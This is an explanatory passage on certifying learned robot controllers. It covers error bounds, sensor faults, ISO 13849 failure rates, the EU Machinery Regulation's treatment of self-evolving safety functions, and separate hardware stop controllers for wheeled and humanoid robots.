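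**Model error.** To guarantee a hard limit, the builder needs to know the largest error, which a short test usually underestimates. By the same calculation as for the 300 trials, after 299 independent braking tests the builder can be 95% confident that at most 1% of future stops under the same conditions will have a larger error than the worst one measured. If the brakes were at worst 0.15 m/s² weaker than the expected 2 m/s², the filter should assume 1.85 m/s², which raises the stopping distance from 1.5 m/s from 56 to 61 cm. This conclusion is invalid if the builder leaves out the worst results as outliers, as the researchers did for the Crazyflie drone.

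**Existence of a safe action.** For the wheeled robot, a computer can step through a grid of the speeds and distances that the filter permits and check that full braking on the worst floor stops the robot before it reaches the wall. The calculation must include the delay before the brakes respond and a margin for states between the grid points. Robots with more joints have too many states for this, so the builder has to sample states near the boundary between safe and unsafe and run the backup controller from each one. The log should also record every time the filter finds no solution. On uneven ground, the H1 humanoid's filter failed to find one too often for an approver to accept it as the only protection.

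### Harm outside every guarantee

None of these methods protects against a harm that nobody specified, such as blocking a fire exit.

Faulty sensors are just as serious, because the proofs assume that the robot knows its state. Suppose a misaligned sensor adds 20 cm to every distance, and the wheeled robot drives at 1.5 m/s. The robot starts to brake when the sensor reads 56.25 cm, but the wall is only 36.25 cm away, so it hits the wall at about 0.9 m/s. According to its readings, the robot never broke the stopping rule. A check like the one by He and colleagues can show whether a policy tolerates small sensor errors, but it covers only errors up to the size the tester chose.

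People can also behave in ways the model leaves out. If someone steps out 40 cm in front of the robot when it is moving at 1.5 m/s, it will still be travelling at about 0.8 m/s when it reaches them, even with full braking on a dry floor. Reachability calculations can allow for moving people, but only up to the speed and acceleration the builder assumed. A lower speed limit near doorways would protect people better than a more accurate model of the corridor.

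### Failure rates in industrial practice

Industry judges safety functions by different figures. ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related control systems in machines, grades a safety function from a to e by how often it fails dangerously, meaning that it can't act when needed. At level d, the probability of a dangerous failure is between one in ten million and one in a million per hour. Level e is ten times stricter. ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, long required level d unless a risk assessment justified another level. Its 2025 edition sets requirements for each function separately. Driverless industrial trucks have their own standard, ISO 3691-4.

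The wheeled robot's episodes, by comparison, last 20 seconds, so it completes up to 180 per hour, and a budget of 0.05 permits nine collisions in that time. This figure is not directly comparable with the previous one, which counts failures of a protective function rather than collisions, but the gap is too large for any reasonable conversion to close.

Driving tests can't close this gap either, because showing with 95% confidence that a function has fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours would take about three million hours without a failure, or 340 years for one robot. Engineers instead calculate the dangerous failure rate from the reliability of the components, the number of independent channels and the share of faults that self-tests detect. The standard addresses software errors separately, through rules for writing and checking the software. A neural network doesn't fit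 easily into this scheme, because component data can't show how often the network will mistake a dangerous state for a safe one.

### European law on safety functions that learn

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will apply from 20 January 2027. Some announcements give the date as 14 January, but IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* explains that a correction in July 2023 changed it. The Regulation exempts machines built specially for research and temporary use in laboratories, which probably covers many of the robots in these experiments. It does not exempt robots sold for use in warehouses.

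The Regulation has one category for safety components that rely on machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and another for machines with such systems built in. According to a European Parliament summary, both need a third-party assessment. For a machine, the assessment covers only the built-in system.

The classification therefore depends on whether the part that learns also provides the protection. A policy that only learns to drive faster would seem to fall outside these categories if something else protects people. SOOPER's switching rule uses a model that changes after every episode, so the rule would seem to be covered if the manufacturer relies on it for protection. The same would seem true of a safety critic that keeps learning while the robot is in use.

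The law is less clear about a critic that stops learning before the robot goes on sale. The certification company Intertek (2025) suggests that the law applies based on what a system can do and not only on when it learns, so a model with fixed parameters might also count. This is one certifier's interpretation. Four industry associations complained that the meaning was unsettled and asked for a delay of at least 24 months, according to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*. European trade unions opposed the delay, and the associations had dropped the request by March 2026. The European Commission has released draft chapters of an official guide, but IBF Solutions warns that their content may still change. Until the meaning is settled, a manufacturer with a learned safety function, even one that no longer learns, should consult an assessment body early.

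Keeping learning out of the safety function does not exempt the robot from the other rules. The European Union also requires that:

- the manufacturer's risk assessment sets the limits of the safety functions and includes hazards that could foreseeably arise as the robot's behaviour evolves;
- neither the robot nor its operators can change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, including while the robot is learning;
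- a robot with self-evolving behaviour stays within its defined task and movement space, and people can correct it at all times;
- safety software can record data about its decisions, which must be kept for one year, and the log of installed versions must cover five years.

The second rule is a problem for methods that loosen their own limits. A builder who wants the wheeled robot to widen its safe region would have to show that no permitted change could be hazardous. A design is much easier to defend if it fixes an outer limit in advance and lets the robot learn only inside it.

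The European Union's newer *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changes some of these requirements but not the starting date. It requires the Commission to add rules for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) concludes that this makes the Machinery Regulation the main legal framework for AI with a safety function in a machine. A robot approved in early 2027 may therefore face additional requirements within two years.

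### Keeping the stop function outside the learner

Manufacturers commonly have a separate safety controller make the final decision to stop. On the wheeled robot, this controller could read a laser scanner and the wheel speed, and apply the brakes through two independent channels. The learner has no access to the controller's settings. Engineers can calculate the controller's failure rate and an outside body can certify it, and neither the failure rate nor the certification changes when the learner updates its policy.

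This separation makes the robot's protection depend much less on what it has learned. Suppose the learner drives dangerously towards the wall nine times an hour. Almost every dangerous failure of the stop function would soon lead to a collision, but at level d such failures occur at most about once in a million hours. A better learner would trigger fewer emergency stops but would hardly change how often the stop function fails.

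The calculated rate applies only if the stop begins early enough. If the controller takes 0.2 s to respond and the worst floor allows braking at only 1 m/s², the robot needs a clear distance of

0.2v + v²/2

At 1.5 m/s, that is about 1.43 m. The protected zone has to shrink as the robot slows down, or the robot could never approach the wall. At 0.7 m from the wall, the formula allows 1 m/s, although the robot could in theory stop from almost 1.7 m/s on a dry floor. The robot can't go faster even if the learner has correctly learned that the floor is dry, because the stop function doesn't use what the learner has learned. This slows the robot, but it also protects people when the learner is wrong about the floor.

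The builder should keep this controller switched on during training and penalize the learner each time the controller stops the robot, so that the learner doesn't come to rely on it. The robot also needs an emergency stop button that works in every operating mode. Under the Machinery Regulation, the button is a backup and cannot replace other protection.

Stopping is harder for robots that have to balance. If a safety controller cuts the power to a walking humanoid, the robot may fall on the person the controller was meant to protect. The Regulation requires an emergency stop to act as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks". A humanoid may therefore need to lower itself to the ground before its motors switch off, which requires its balance controller to keep working during the emergency.
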